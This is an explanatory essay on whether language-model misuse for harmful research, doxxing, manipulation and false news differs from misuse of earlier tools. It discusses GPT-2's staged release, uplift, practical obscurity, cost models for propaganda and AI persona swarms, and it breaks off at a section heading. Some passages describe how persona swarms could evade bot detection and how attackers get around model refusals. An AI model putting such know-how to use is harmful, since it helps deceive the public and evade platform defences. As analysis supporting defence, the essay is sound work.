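# Misuse of language models for harmful research, doxxing, manipulation and false news: which harms are distinctive to AI

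## What misuse means and how AI could change a harm

Misusing a language model means deliberately using it to harm others. People can use one to look for dangerous scientific knowledge, expose or track individuals, manipulate opinion, or fabricate news. All four harms existed before AI, and researchers, companies and critics disagree about whether AI adds very little to them, makes them cheaper to carry out, or gives people abilities they used to lack.

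### Language models, chatbots and agents

A language model is a computer program that continues text. It computes how probable each possible next word is, selects one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers train the program by running it over a vast body of writing and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions come close to what people wrote. OpenAI, which later released ChatGPT, trained its GPT-2 model on 8 million web pages solely to predict the next word, according to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019). Those pages include examples of people answering questions, translating and summarising, and the model acquired a rudimentary ability to do the same. Developers of current models add further training so that the models follow instructions and decline some requests.

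A chatbot is a language model that the user talks to through a conversation window. It produces text, and the user decides what to do with it. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a search engine, a web browser, a place to run code or a file for notes, so it can issue commands as well as write sentences. If a user wants the parking rules of ten towns, a chatbot without tools can offer only what it learned in training. An agent can search for each town's rules, open the page and record them until the list is complete. Many chatbots now include search, so the distinction is blurry, but it matters for misuse because an agent can take over legwork that the user of a plain chatbot still has to do.

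### Misuse and malfunction

Misuse is the intentional use of AI for outcomes that are harmful from the victim's point of view. This definition comes from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), which leaves unintended harms to other researchers. For example, a chatbot that mistakenly gives a parent the wrong dose of a medicine has malfunctioned. It would be misuse if someone had the chatbot write a fake health notice with the same wrong dose and circulated it, even if the two texts were identical. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adopts the 2018 definition and distinguishes misuse from attacks on AI systems themselves, such as adding bad data to a model's training.

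When misuse is defined by purpose, the text of a request often does not show whether it is misuse. For example, a student and a poisoner can ask the same question about a toxin. Brundage and colleagues attributed this to AI being "dual-use" in the same sense that human intelligence is, and they doubted that researchers could avoid the problem by building only harmless systems.

### Four kinds of misuse and the earlier tools for each

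Harmful research means seeking scientific or technical knowledge in order to cause harm. Someone who hopes to make a biological weapon might ask a model to explain published papers on a pathogen. Before language models, that person could use libraries, textbooks and search engines, and a government or a rich group could also hire scientists.

Doxxing means publishing someone's identity, address or other private details without consent, usually to expose them to harm. A reader furious with an anonymous blogger might use an AI agent to look for her real name and post it along with her address. Earlier doxxers used search engines, phone books, public records and sometimes a private detective, and their main constraint was the hours this took.

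Manipulation here means trying to change people's opinions by deception. For example, a government might use a model to write posts for several hundred invented "local residents" who all oppose the same law. An organized campaign of this kind is called an influence operation, and it usually hides who is behind it. Influence operations are not new either. OpenAI's 2019 announcement already quoted a description of "robotic tools, fake accounts and dedicated teams" being used against people online.

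False news is fabricated or falsified material presented as news, such as an invented report of a candidate's arrest, written in the style of a local paper and released the day before a vote. A hired writer could always produce such a report. Faking pictures took more skill, but people did that too. Hugh Zhang's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) describes how Stalin erased executed rivals from historical photographs, decades before editing software existed, and how propagandists rewrote the slogans on demonstrators' signs.

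False news and manipulation overlap, since influence operations often spread false news, but they raise separate questions. One can ask how much false news there is and whether readers think it is real, while for manipulation the question is whether it changes anyone's opinion.

### Uplift, baseline and marginal risk

People could do all of this before language models, so showing that a model can help doesn't show how much it changes the harm. The useful measure is uplift, which is how much better someone does at a task with AI than with a stated alternative, called the baseline. For example, if 20 in 100 beginners can complete a task with a search engine and 30 in 100 can with a language model, the uplift over search is 10 percentage points. If 29 in 100 could already complete it with last year's model, the new model's uplift over that model is 1 point. Both figures are correct, so an uplift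 figure means little unless its baseline is stated.

Marginal risk is the risk that a model adds to the risk that already exists. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues built a method of assessment around this idea in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), and they give contrasting examples. A model that supplies biological information from Wikipedia duplicates an existing risk. They judge that image models tuned by users to produce sexual pictures of one particular person add considerable risk. Photoshop had long made such pictures possible, but people without editing skills can now make them.

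A model that makes one step of a project much easier provides large uplift on that step, but it may add almost no marginal risk if the step never stopped anyone.

### Three ways AI can change a threat

Brundage and colleagues, whose report grew out of a 2017 workshop at Oxford, expected AI to expand existing threats, introduce new ones, and change what a typical attack looks like.

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" uses spear phishing to illustrate how AI could expand an existing threat. In spear phishing, a fraudster poses as a friend or colleague and sends the victim a personal message to get money or secrets. Doing this well takes skill and labour, because the fraudster has to pick a worthwhile target, study that person's social and professional circle and write something plausible. If software does part of this work, the method stays the same, but more people can attempt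 it, conceivably even people who do not speak the victim's language. Each of them can also attempt it more often and target people who were previously not worth the effort. The argument depends on AI systems being efficient and scalable. A system is efficient if, once trained, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a human could, and scalable if more computing power or more copies let it do many more such tasks. A facial recognition system is both, since its owner can run it on many cameras for far less than the wages of human watchers.

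"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" gives the imitation of voices as an example of a new threat. Most people cannot mimic a stranger convincingly or assemble a fake recording by hand, but speech synthesis systems were already learning to copy individual voices in 2018. These systems let people do something they could not have done before with any amount of time, so saved labour does not explain the change.

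AI could change the typical attack because attackers have usually had to choose between many crude attempts and a few good ones. Generic phishing emails almost never work, so they make money only in bulk, while tailored emails work better but take too much work to send to everyone. If AI reduces that trade-off, tailored attacks will become the norm. Brundage and colleagues also expected attacks to become harder to trace and more likely to exploit weaknesses in AI systems.

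"Distinctive to AI" can therefore mean any of three things: much more of an existing harm, a harm that was out of reach before, or an existing harm whose typical form has become worse. These categories can overlap, and the 2018 report uses spear phishing as an example of both expansion and changed character. They also don't separate abilities that are new to the world from those that are new only to a particular person, an important distinction for harmful research. When a beginner gains an expert's skill, Brundage and colleagues can count it as expansion because more people can now attack, even though the ability is new to the beginner. Whether this is a change of degree or of kind depends on whether one considers the world as a whole or the individual.

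These were forecasts of likely threats, inferred from properties of AI. They covered only technology that existed or seemed plausible within five years, and they applied only if adequate defences did not appear in that time.

### The staged release of GPT-2

A year later, on 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2 but declined to publish the full model. According to Zhang, no AI laboratory had previously withheld work in the name of safety. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or faked posts, and automate spam and phishing. It was concerned that GPT-2 and other technologies were making fake content and disinformation campaigns cheaper. It released a version about 8% of the full size, called the decision an experiment, and conceded that other researchers could reproduce the model.

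GPT-2 was weak by today's standards. It produced a reasonable passage about half the time on familiar topics, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, reported that many academics thought the model was nothing special and the secrecy was a bid for publicity. He thought the complaint about the model missed the point, but he was torn about whether OpenAI should release it. A delay would give everyone some months to prepare. But he thought the most likely serious abuser was a foreign power, which could easily pay the roughly $100,000 he estimated it would cost to build an equivalent, while small organizations that might use the same technology to detect and answer disinformation could not. The digital-rights group EFF took no side on the withholding but objected that OpenAI had hinted at dangers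 without supporting the claims.

Zhang based his objection on a distinction between destructive technologies, such as chemical weapons, and deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. In his view, societies have to restrict access to destructive technologies because knowing about a bomb does not protect anyone from it. They should publicize deceptive ones, because a deception loses much of its force once people know it is possible. He argued that society had come through thirty years of Photoshop in decent shape because everybody knew about it. He added that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for direct misuse. In the showpiece, a story about unicorns, the animals had one horn in the first sentence and four in the second. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply also published in The Gradient, argued that the comparison fails because fake media had never been so easy to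 make and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

OpenAI then published larger versions of GPT-2: one about a quarter of the full size in May, one about half in August, and the whole model in November. The last release made GPT-2 what is now called an open-weight model. Anyone can download and run such a model's files, so its developer can't monitor its use or withdraw it. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's account of the process, presents the gaps between releases as time to study risks and benefits.

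OpenAI reported in August that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. In a Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, though a person had chosen which GPT-2 articles they saw. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that the model could produce propaganda for four ideologies after extra training. These studies showed that the capability was real, at least with a human editor, but in November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had found only some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, and acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat.

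The lack of detected GPT-2 misuse over nine months is weak evidence because it has several possible explanations. The model may have written too poorly to be worth using, propagandists may have been content with the writers they already employed, or some people may have misused it without being noticed. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as text generators grew more coherent. They have since improved so much that GPT-2 is a poor guide to current models.

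People in the debate over GPT-2's staged release judged the model against three different baselines. Zhang compared it with Photoshop, and OpenAI compared it with the cost of human labour. Chip Huyen, a deep learning engineer interviewed in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019), doubted that the staged release had achieved much in this case because others could so easily copy the work. That amounts to comparing GPT-2 with the replicas that would exist anyway. Because their baselines differed, the three would probably have gone on disagreeing even if they had all the facts.

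### Where the three views part

One view is that earlier tools already allowed these harms. Anyone determined enough could find the papers, trace the blogger or hire the writers, and AI mostly gives them another way to do it. Zhang argues this from the example of Photoshop. A second view is that the acts are old but lower cost and larger scale change the harm. Forging a thousand articles, or searching for the name behind every hostile account, is a different problem from doing it once. OpenAI worried about this in 2019. The third view is that AI gives people abilities they lacked, such as imitating voices or, for beginners, doing a specialist's work.

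These views are more compatible than they sound. The same model may only save money for an intelligence service that already employs writers and chemists, but it could give a lone amateur a new skill. Much of the dispute is therefore about who the dangerous users are, and the rest is about what used to hold them back. If it was the price of labour, cheaper text and searching should produce more harm, and if it was missing knowledge, a model that explains things well could matter a great deal. But the obstacle may have been something a language model does not supply, such as laboratory practice or attentive readers.

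## The view that earlier tools already allowed these harms

People who think AI adds little to these harms argue that writing and searching were seldom the hard part. Someone planning harmful research also needs materials and practical skill, someone spreading false news or propaganda needs an audience, and a doxxer needs a reason to hurt somebody. On this view, a program that writes and searches faster removes an obstacle that stopped few people.

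### The hard part of each harm

The case is clearest for biology. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept that AI may lower some information barriers. But an attacker would still have to obtain materials, get access to specialized equipment and apply tacit know-how, the skill that people learn by practice and rarely write down. Only laboratory trials can show how much of that practice AI explanations of published papers replace.

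*Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) describes attention as "the main bottleneck" for persuasion, because people can take in only so much and a message nobody sees has no effect. Even messages that reach people tend to have little effect. Simon and Altay cite a field experiment in which a campaign showed 1.7 million persuadable voters an average of 754 political ads over eight months. The effect was minimal, so cheaper text would not have helped that campaign much.

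The argument about motive in doxxing is less developed. Simon and Altay come closest to it when they discuss people who use AI to harass women, minorities and political opponents. They think this behaviour reflects the person more than the tool, since "racists and misogynists have always found ways to harm others." By the same reasoning, a reader furious enough to expose a blogger would have spent the weekend searching anyway. This is the weakest of the four arguments, because motives vary in strength. Someone with a mild grudge might not spend a weekend searching but might make a two-minute request to an agent. Simon and Altay themselves mention, while discussing political advertising, experiments in which GPT-4 guessed people's locations and occupations from their Reddit posts.

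### More, better and more personal false content

False news has received the fullest treatment. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) say they think three fears about generative AI (AI that produces text, images or sound) are overblown: that it will increase the quantity of false content, improve the quality of that content, and tailor it to individual readers.

On quantity, they argue that demand limits how much false content people consume. A larger supply would matter only if falsehoods were scarce or if many people were looking for them without success, and they see no evidence of either. Free misinformation is already everywhere online, yet the average user consumes very little of it, and a small group of very active users consumes most of it. These users have no special access, but they tend to trust institutions less or to be stronger partisans. Similarly,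 people can easily find conspiracy theories in any country, but the theories are more popular in more corrupt ones.

Simon, Altay and Mercier accept that a professional look can make a source more credible. But forgers could already get that look with Photoshop, and they often don't bother, perhaps because a polished fake is less appealing or seems less authentic. Most people also get their news from a few mainstream outlets, so they would not see the better fakes. And AI can improve reliable news too. Because reliable content is so much more common, AI would have to raise the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable content to shift the balance toward misinformation. For example, if people read 50 reliable stories for every false one, a 1% increase in reliable reading adds half a story, and false reading would have to grow by 50% to add as much.

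This calculation concerns the balance between the true and false news people read, but harm may not depend on that balance. Reading one more accurate story about the economy does not help a voter who has just read a fake report that her polling station has closed.

Simon, Altay and Mercier pointed out that AI can write a different message for every reader, but someone still has to pay to deliver each one. They also argued that language models had no direct information about their users, which severely limited how personal the content could be. Studies of targeted political advertising have mostly found small effects that depend on context.

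That last point soon became outdated. Two years later, Simon and Altay noted that ChatGPT and Gemini could remember a user's preferences and that models could infer people's traits from what they write. They also became less optimistic about quality, assuming that cheaper high-quality content would help producers of misinformation more than reliable publishers, who have reputations to protect. The claims about demand and the cost of delivery have held up better, and AI-made falsehoods were only a small share of what fact-checkers caught in the 2024 elections. The case therefore now depends more on how audiences behave and less on the limits of models.

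Some evidence suggests that audiences are easier to win than this. In *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe*, the fact-checking organization Science Feedback (2026) compared accounts by how many interactions each post drew per 1,000 followers. Low-credibility accounts did better than credible ones on every platform except LinkedIn. But an account with a few devoted followers would score well on this measure, and one would expect such accounts if a small group seeks out false content. The finding is therefore stronger evidence against the idea that people ignore misinformation than against the idea that demand drives it. Simon, Altay and Mercier also relied mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies with competitive media and did not rule out larger effects elsewhere.

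Some who hold this view see the fears as part of a long history of moral panics about new media. Simon and Altay connect the fears to what the psychologist Amy Orben calls the "Sisyphean cycle of technology panics", in which the public and institutions overreact to one technology after another. They attribute this partly to people's tendency to think others are more gullible than themselves. This history is a good reason for some initial scepticism, but it can't settle a particular case, because some alarms were justified. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that when malicious software began to spread over the internet, it completely upset the balance between attackers and defenders for a while, and 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

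### Defences outside the model

*AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) considers where misuse could be stopped and argues that whether a capability is harmful depends on context, which a model often lacks. In spear phishing, for example, the model receives only a request for a persuasive email, which doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud. Refusing all such requests would deny honest marketers a useful tool, while allowing them would help fraudsters. Giving the model much more information about each user could help it judge intent, but would put private data at risk.

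They conclude that the main defences belong downstream of the model, where an attacker has to use its output. Defences against phishing include email filters, browser protections and staff training, and defences against biological weapons include checks on people who try to buy the materials. These defences work whether or not the attacker used AI. The security engineer Eric Rescorla (2026) agrees that preventing misuse by sophisticated users is impractical.

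Narayanan and Kapoor accept that training a model to refuse can hinder casual attackers. This concession is important because AI could make the most difference to those attackers. An intelligence service will get around a refusal or build its own model, but a beginner may give up. Also, whether a request is harmful doesn't always depend on context. *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* reports that some people think certain outputs are harmful in themselves and that developers can prevent them most efficiently in the model. Sexual images of children are an obvious example.

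Someone can agree with Narayanan and Kapoor about defences and still think that AI adds a good deal of risk, and they partly accept this themselves. Their best-known argument is that AI will change the economy slowly because organizations take a long time to adopt it, but in May 2026 they pointed out that attackers don't have to wait for any organization. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that they expected highly capable models to remain widely available and wanted resilience, the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm, to become central to managing AI's risks. Narayanan and Kapoor think familiar kinds of defence can handle AI misuse if governments invest in them, which is a weaker claim than that AI changes little.

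### Photo editing, spam and search engines

The comparison with photo editing, which Zhang used in the GPT-2 debate, works fairly well for false news. Simon, Altay and Mercier report that journalists and fact-checkers struggle more with crude edits and real pictures taken out of context than with deepfakes (realistic AI-made imitations of people). If forgers could make better fakes but mostly chose not to, the quality of their fakes probably did not limit them.

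The comparison with Photoshop works badly where the image itself does the harm, as with fake sexual images of a real person. Kapoor and colleagues warn that AI-generated child abuse material may overwhelm the police. More generally, people got used to Photoshop when making a convincing fake still took skill. The two sides disagree about whether people will cope as well with fakes that anyone can make in seconds, and past experience with Photoshop can't settle that.

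People can tolerate many unwanted messages if someone filters them, as email providers do with spam. Filtering works when a provider sits between sender and reader and can check for signs other than the wording, such as a link to a malicious site. A long private conversation meant to change someone's politics may contain no such sign. Doxxing is harder still to deal with, because readers may remember a person's address even after a platform deletes the post.

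People worried that search engines would let anyone look up dangerous information. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any description of bomb-making on the internet. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly aided a crime through their instructions. Kapoor and Narayanan cite this as one of several cases showing that governments should not restrict a new technology by default.

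A language model is comparable to a search engine when it only repeats what a search would have found. But a model can also answer follow-up questions, which helps a beginner who can't work out what a page means. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, considers "barrier reduction" the most immediate misuse risk where AI and biology overlap, partly because models can help users reason through their work and troubleshoot it. The view that a model is just a better search engine rests on the disputed assumption that this help makes little difference.

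### Whether the old obstacles will last

Critics mainly reply that obstacles that held back people with weaker tools may not hold back people with better ones. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project expects AI to start repeatedly improving itself within two to ten years, and expects the resulting models to make Narayanan and Kapoor's "well it can't possibly do this" calculations irrelevant. The journalist Derek Thompson, whom Kapoor and Narayanan were answering in May 2026, argues that AI's risks are emergent and that even its developers do not know all of them. If he is right, nobody can list in advance the obstacles that will contain those risks.

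One can reply to this view without forecasting runaway progress. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, points in *Preparing for the "Bio Mythos" Moment* to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model that can find and exploit weaknesses in the software behind power grids, banks and hospitals. Its arrival quickly made urgent a risk that policymakers had treated as speculative. SecureBio wants governments to prepare before the same happens in biology. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, admitted that they had underestimated how quickly capabilities could improve in areas such as cybersecurity. They now call for investment in defences against other specific risks, including biological ones.

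Hacking is an unusually favourable case for AI, though, because an agent can carry out the whole attack on a computer. It can't do laboratory work that way, or make uninterested voters read what it writes. Some of these obstacles are likely to last longer than others. Better explanations from a model don't reduce the need for materials and equipment, which remains an obstacle as long as suppliers keep checking their customers. The need for tacit know-how is a less durable obstacle, since good coaching could replace some practice.

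Outsiders have to pay for voters' attention, but a company whose chatbot voters already consult does not. Simon and Altay can't rule out that AI companies would use their systems this way, though they expect regulation and a public backlash to restrain them. A chatbot that poses as a friend might also get attention that an advertisement would not. In 2023 Simon, Altay and Mercier mentioned this possibility only in a footnote, as entirely speculative. In 2025 Simon and Altay gave it a full section but remained doubtful, partly because people rarely seem to change their politics even for a spouse.

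### Evidence that would count against the view

If novices completed practical laboratory work much more often with AI than with a search engine, that would be strong evidence against this view on harmful research. Higher written test scores would not be enough, because the view's defenders already accept that models can explain things.

For doxxing, evidence against this view would be that people now expose strangers over minor annoyances, or expose many people whom nobody used to think worth hours of searching. A determined stalker's use of AI would prove little, since he might have succeeded without it.

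To make persuasion more harmful than earlier tools did, AI would have to change the opinions of people who encounter it in ordinary life, and do so more cheaply than existing campaign methods. Simon and Altay note that in the experiments where chatbots changed people's minds, participants were paid to talk to them, so the experiments did not test the supposedly hard step of getting people to engage with a chatbot in the first place.

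For false news, the view would be weaker if fake articles gained readers outside the small group that already looks for them, but not if the articles only grew in number. Simon and Altay argue that if AI had swayed voters en masse in 2024, the effect would probably have shown up as gaps between polls and results or unusual patterns of voter engagement. They think the evidence rules out strong effects but not subtler ones, which are much harder to detect. An effect too small for any of these methods to find could still decide a close election.

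## The view that lower cost and larger scale change the harm

AI can make a harm worse without giving anyone a new ability, because the effort required to hurt people is much of what protects them. If a skilled person needs a day to find out who runs an anonymous account, almost nobody will do it to a stranger over a rude comment. The commenter is safe only because identifying her takes so much work. Once the search takes five minutes and costs less than a coffee, she loses that protection, even if the search finds nothing that a detective would have missed.

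People who hold this view can accept much of what sceptics say about earlier tools, but they argue that a harm can become more common even if it was already possible.

### Practical obscurity

Lawyers call this kind of protection practical obscurity. Facts have it if they are public but so scattered, or so tedious to retrieve, that hardly anyone will gather them. Paper court files are the usual example. Anyone could read them, but only by going to the courthouse and asking a clerk to fetch them from a back room. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Public Records on the Internet* calls the protection this gave the people named in the files de facto privacy.

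The term comes from the 1989 US Supreme Court decision *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*. The Reporters Committee, which lost the case, recounted it in *Out of sight, out of bounds* (2009). In 1978 the Committee and a CBS reporter asked the FBI for the rap sheets (records of arrests and convictions) of four brothers whom Pennsylvania investigators had linked to organized crime. The arrests and convictions were public, but anyone who wanted them all would have had to visit several county courthouses and sheriffs' offices. The FBI had begun to combine such records on computers. It released each brother's sheet only after he died, and eventually Charles Medico was the only one still alive.

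The Court let the FBI withhold his sheet because it found that he had a privacy interest in the compilation, even though each entry was public somewhere, and that the sheet would reveal little about what the government was doing. Justice Stevens cited Congress's concern about "the implications of computerized data banks for personal privacy". The idea that making information easy to gather can itself invade privacy is decades older than language models.

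The decision concerns what government agencies must release. It doesn't stop anyone from compiling the same sheet by visiting every courthouse, but this hardly mattered in 1989 because so few people would bother. If an AI agent can collect scattered facts from the open web, people who want the compilation no longer need to request it from an agency that could refuse.

Practical obscurity was weakening before AI. In 2004, while considering whether to put court records online, Utah's Judicial Council wrote that the idea might turn out to be "a quaint, Luddite notion" but still helped to balance public access against privacy. It recommended online access anyway. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) argue that language models have now ended practical obscurity for pseudonymous accounts, mostly by cutting the cost of work that a skilled investigator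 could already do.

Obscurity also has drawbacks. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press objects to the decision because arrest records show how the government chooses which cases to pursue, and because courts have since used the decision to keep other records closed. Easy searching helps journalists as much as it helps stalkers. The worry about it is that people decided what to post, and governments decided what to publish, when searching took much more effort.

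### Propaganda at a lower price

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues (2023) applied similar reasoning to propaganda in *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations*. Their forecast grew out of a project by OpenAI and two university centres, which brought 30 experts together in October 2021. The forecast covers who runs influence operations, how those people behave and what they write.

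They expected lower costs to attract more propagandists and to favour firms that run campaigns for hire. Some of these firms look like ordinary marketing agencies, so an AI company that screens its customers would probably accept them. An outsider already needed little to fake public comments in 2019, when a Harvard medical student sent text written by GPT-2 to an Idaho consultation on Medicaid, a public health insurance programme, as if ordinary citizens had written it. Volunteers later could not tell these comments from human ones.

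Propagandists could post more and test more messages on one platform before spreading them to others. They could publish a different article for every combination of reader characteristics, which no staff of human writers could manage. They could also have chatbots argue with people one on one.

Goldstein and colleagues expected the content to improve most for propagandists who don't know their targets' language or culture. They also expected it to become harder to detect. Bot networks used to be easier to spot because they posted identical text. A fake news site about Syria run by Russian military intelligence was exposed after an editor noticed that its invented journalists had plagiarized one another. Operators linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian propaganda organization, then hired real freelancers, who looked into the outlets they were writing for and exposed them. An operator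 with a language model can generate new text every time without hiring freelancers who might expose the operation.

Goldstein and colleagues also worked out when a model saves money. Suppose a writer earns w dollars an hour and writes h posts in that time, so each post costs w/h. With a model, someone at the same wage reviews r drafts an hour instead. If a share p of the drafts is usable, the reviewer goes through 1/p drafts for each good one, at a cost of w/(p × r). If running the model costs almost nothing, it is cheaper than the writer whenever r/h is greater than 1/p. For example, if one draft in five is usable, the model saves money if a person can review more than five drafts in the time it takes to write one post.

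For example, at $20 an hour, a writer who produces 10 posts an hour costs $2 a post. A reviewer who reads 100 model-written drafts an hour and keeps a fifth of them costs $1 a post. If every draft is usable, the cost drops to 20 cents, nearly all of it for reading. To go much lower, the operator has to stop reading the drafts. A propagandist who only wants to cause chaos might do that even with an unreliable model, since a few incoherent posts would not harm the campaign.

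This calculation covers only the writing, not distribution or the audience, which sceptics consider the harder part. In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations*, Musser (2023) modelled the costs further and examined the value of companies monitoring the models they host. Monitoring would presumably achieve little if an open-weight model could write the material equally well.

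### AI personas that imitate agreement

By 2026 the argument had moved from the low cost of generating text to the low cost of simulating people. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to responses in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms.

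Older bot networks repeated fixed scripts to make a topic trend. With a swarm, one person could run thousands of personas that stay in a community for a long time, use its slang and post at irregular hours. The operator could also have them test many versions of a message and spread the ones that worked best.

Schroeder and colleagues mainly fear false agreement. People form opinions partly by looking at what others seem to think, but many voices are better evidence than one only if they are independent. Suppose a mother sees 40 accounts in a local parents' group turn against a clinic over one winter. If a single operator controls 30 of them, she has heard from only 11 people, but she will probably give their opinion the weight of 40. The posts can mislead her in this way without containing any false statement about the clinic.

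This partly answers the sceptics' point about attention, because the personas join conversations that people already follow. But they would have to pass as members of the group. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies the argument to Africa, describes how an operator could combine names, accents, religious symbols and political memories to make a persona seem to belong. An operator could also use a swarm to abuse a journalist or dissident, who might leave public life before anyone established that the abuse was coordinated.

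The evidence for all this is uneven, and Schroeder and colleagues call the harms conditional. Their main historical example is the Internet Research Agency's Twitter campaign of 2016, in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think the campaign illustrates how cost and slow adjustment limit operations run by humans. Sceptics would interpret the same figures as showing that the campaign had plenty of text but too few people who wanted to read it. The example can't show whether cost and slow adjustment or a lack of interested readers held the campaign back.

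Other researchers have questioned the effects of swarms more than their feasibility. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026), who also worked on the 2023 forecast, accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns but considers it an open question whether those campaigns influence public opinion. Even *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* presents the infiltration of political communities only as "a plausible scenario".

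*AI swarms and democracy* (Gollwitzer, 2026) reports a Delphi study, a survey in which experts rate statements and then re-rate those they disagreed on. Sixty-three experts from eight fields proposed threats and remedies, and 47 of them did the first rating. They judged 29 of 41 threats likely within two years. They rated false political narratives the most likely threat, and swayed elections the most severe but least likely. These forecasts can't confirm that the threat is real, but they show that one can expect AI swarms to appear and make online discussion worse without expecting them to decide elections.

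### From lower cost to greater harm

The cases of the rap sheet, the cheap post and the swarm all rest on what one can call the threshold argument:

1. AI lowers the cost of an attempt.
2. People therefore make more attempts.
3. Some of these attempts reach kinds of people who were never worth the cost before.
4. Together the attempts exceed what existing defences can handle.

All four steps are empirical. If attackers weigh gain against cost, we can deduce only that a lower cost won't reduce the number of targets worth attacking. We need evidence to know how much that number will increase.

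The claim that AI lowers cost has the best support, at least for writing and searching. Lower cost would increase attempts only if cost was limiting them, which it may not have been for a government that already employs writers. There is some evidence of growth. Schroeder and colleagues cite *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025), a study of a Russian-linked site that adopted AI, for the claim that such tools can raise output without a loss of credibility.

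A fall in price creates new kinds of victim only when it crosses a threshold, the most that someone would pay to harm them. Suppose that, of 10,000 people with anonymous accounts, ten have an enemy who would pay $300 to unmask them, and 2,000 have someone who would pay $3 but no more. A fall in price from $300 to $100 puts nobody new at risk, but at $3 the number at risk jumps from ten to about 2,000. Earlier price cuts that did little damage are therefore poor evidence about the next one. The size of the jump depends on how many people hold mild grudges and would act on them at all, which nobody can work out from the price alone. The same reasoning applies to governments that pursue their critics abroad. Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026), in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, think AI is already expanding this form of repression.

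A defence can also have a threshold above which it fails. A moderation team that can check 500 reports a day copes easily with 400, but at 600 it falls further behind every day. Other defences fail because they depend on people taking effort as evidence, as when an official who gets a long letter assumes that a citizen cared enough to write it. Goldstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers sent more than 30,000 emails, half written by GPT-3 and half by students, to 7,132 state legislators. On some topics the legislators answered the machine-written emails only slightly less often, and on others there was no detectable difference.

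People could flood officials with fake comments before AI. In 2017, false and repeated comments made up much of the public response to a US consultation on internet regulation. Officials can find repeated comments by searching for duplicates, but that check fails if a language model words each one differently. Officials might then stop treating the number of comments as a sign of public feeling, which would hurt the citizens who really wrote.

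The argument fits some harms better than others. The effort of searching for personal information used to protect people from doxxing, and easier searching can remove that protection even without a large number of attempts. In harmful research, a few capable attempts could matter more than thousands of weak ones.

### Attackers who don't want volume, and cheaper defences

Some attackers may have no use for more volume. After bots flooded Twitter with repeated posts, the company changed how it selected trending topics to reduce the bots' effect. Goldstein and colleagues report that some well-funded state propagandists have since moved toward more carefully developed personas run by people. If an intelligence service prefers a few convincing fakes to thousands of poor ones, it was not limited by the cost of producing text.

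Defenders of this view can reply that good fakes were expensive and that AI lowers their price too, as Brundage and colleagues expected it to do for tailored phishing emails. This is reasonable, but it depends on AI personas being able to stay convincing for months among people who know one another, and Schroeder and colleagues give no example of this. They also note that private sellers already offer coordinated influence operations "at remarkably low costs". If so, AI may save those sellers' customers less than the argument suggests.

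AI also lowers defenders' costs. A platform can use it to look for accounts whose activity is too closely coordinated to be chance, without judging whether their posts are true. But Schroeder and colleagues doubt that defence will simply keep pace. Outrage and fear often spread more easily than careful correction, and honest campaigners can't impersonate people. Platforms may also be slow to remove fake accounts because they inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. Requiring proof that a human runs each account would make AI swarms more expensive, but millions of people online have no identification, and dissidents may need to stay anonymous.

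Most of these obstacles have little to do with the cost of detection. In Gollwitzer's study, experts rated none of 39 countermeasures as both effective and feasible. They rated the most effective ones, such as making platforms liable, low on feasibility, for reasons that were more political than technical. Lower costs help attackers and defenders only where cost was holding them back.

Some defences are also harder to share than others. A platform can spread the cost of one good detector over millions of users, but someone who has posted under a pseudonym for ten years has to protect herself. She could use AI to check what her old posts reveal and delete some of them, but she can't delete copies that other people have saved.

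## The view that AI gives people abilities they lacked

Some uses of AI are hard to describe as an easier version of something older. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* warns that AI could change misuse in kind as well as in degree. An ability can be new to one person and familiar to another, so testing this means asking what a person could not do with the nearest earlier tool they had.

Three abilities are the most likely to be new: tutoring a novice in a specialist field by answering the novice's own questions, holding a separate persuasive conversation with each of millions of people, and carrying out a whole project with little supervision.

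### A tutor that answers a novice's own questions

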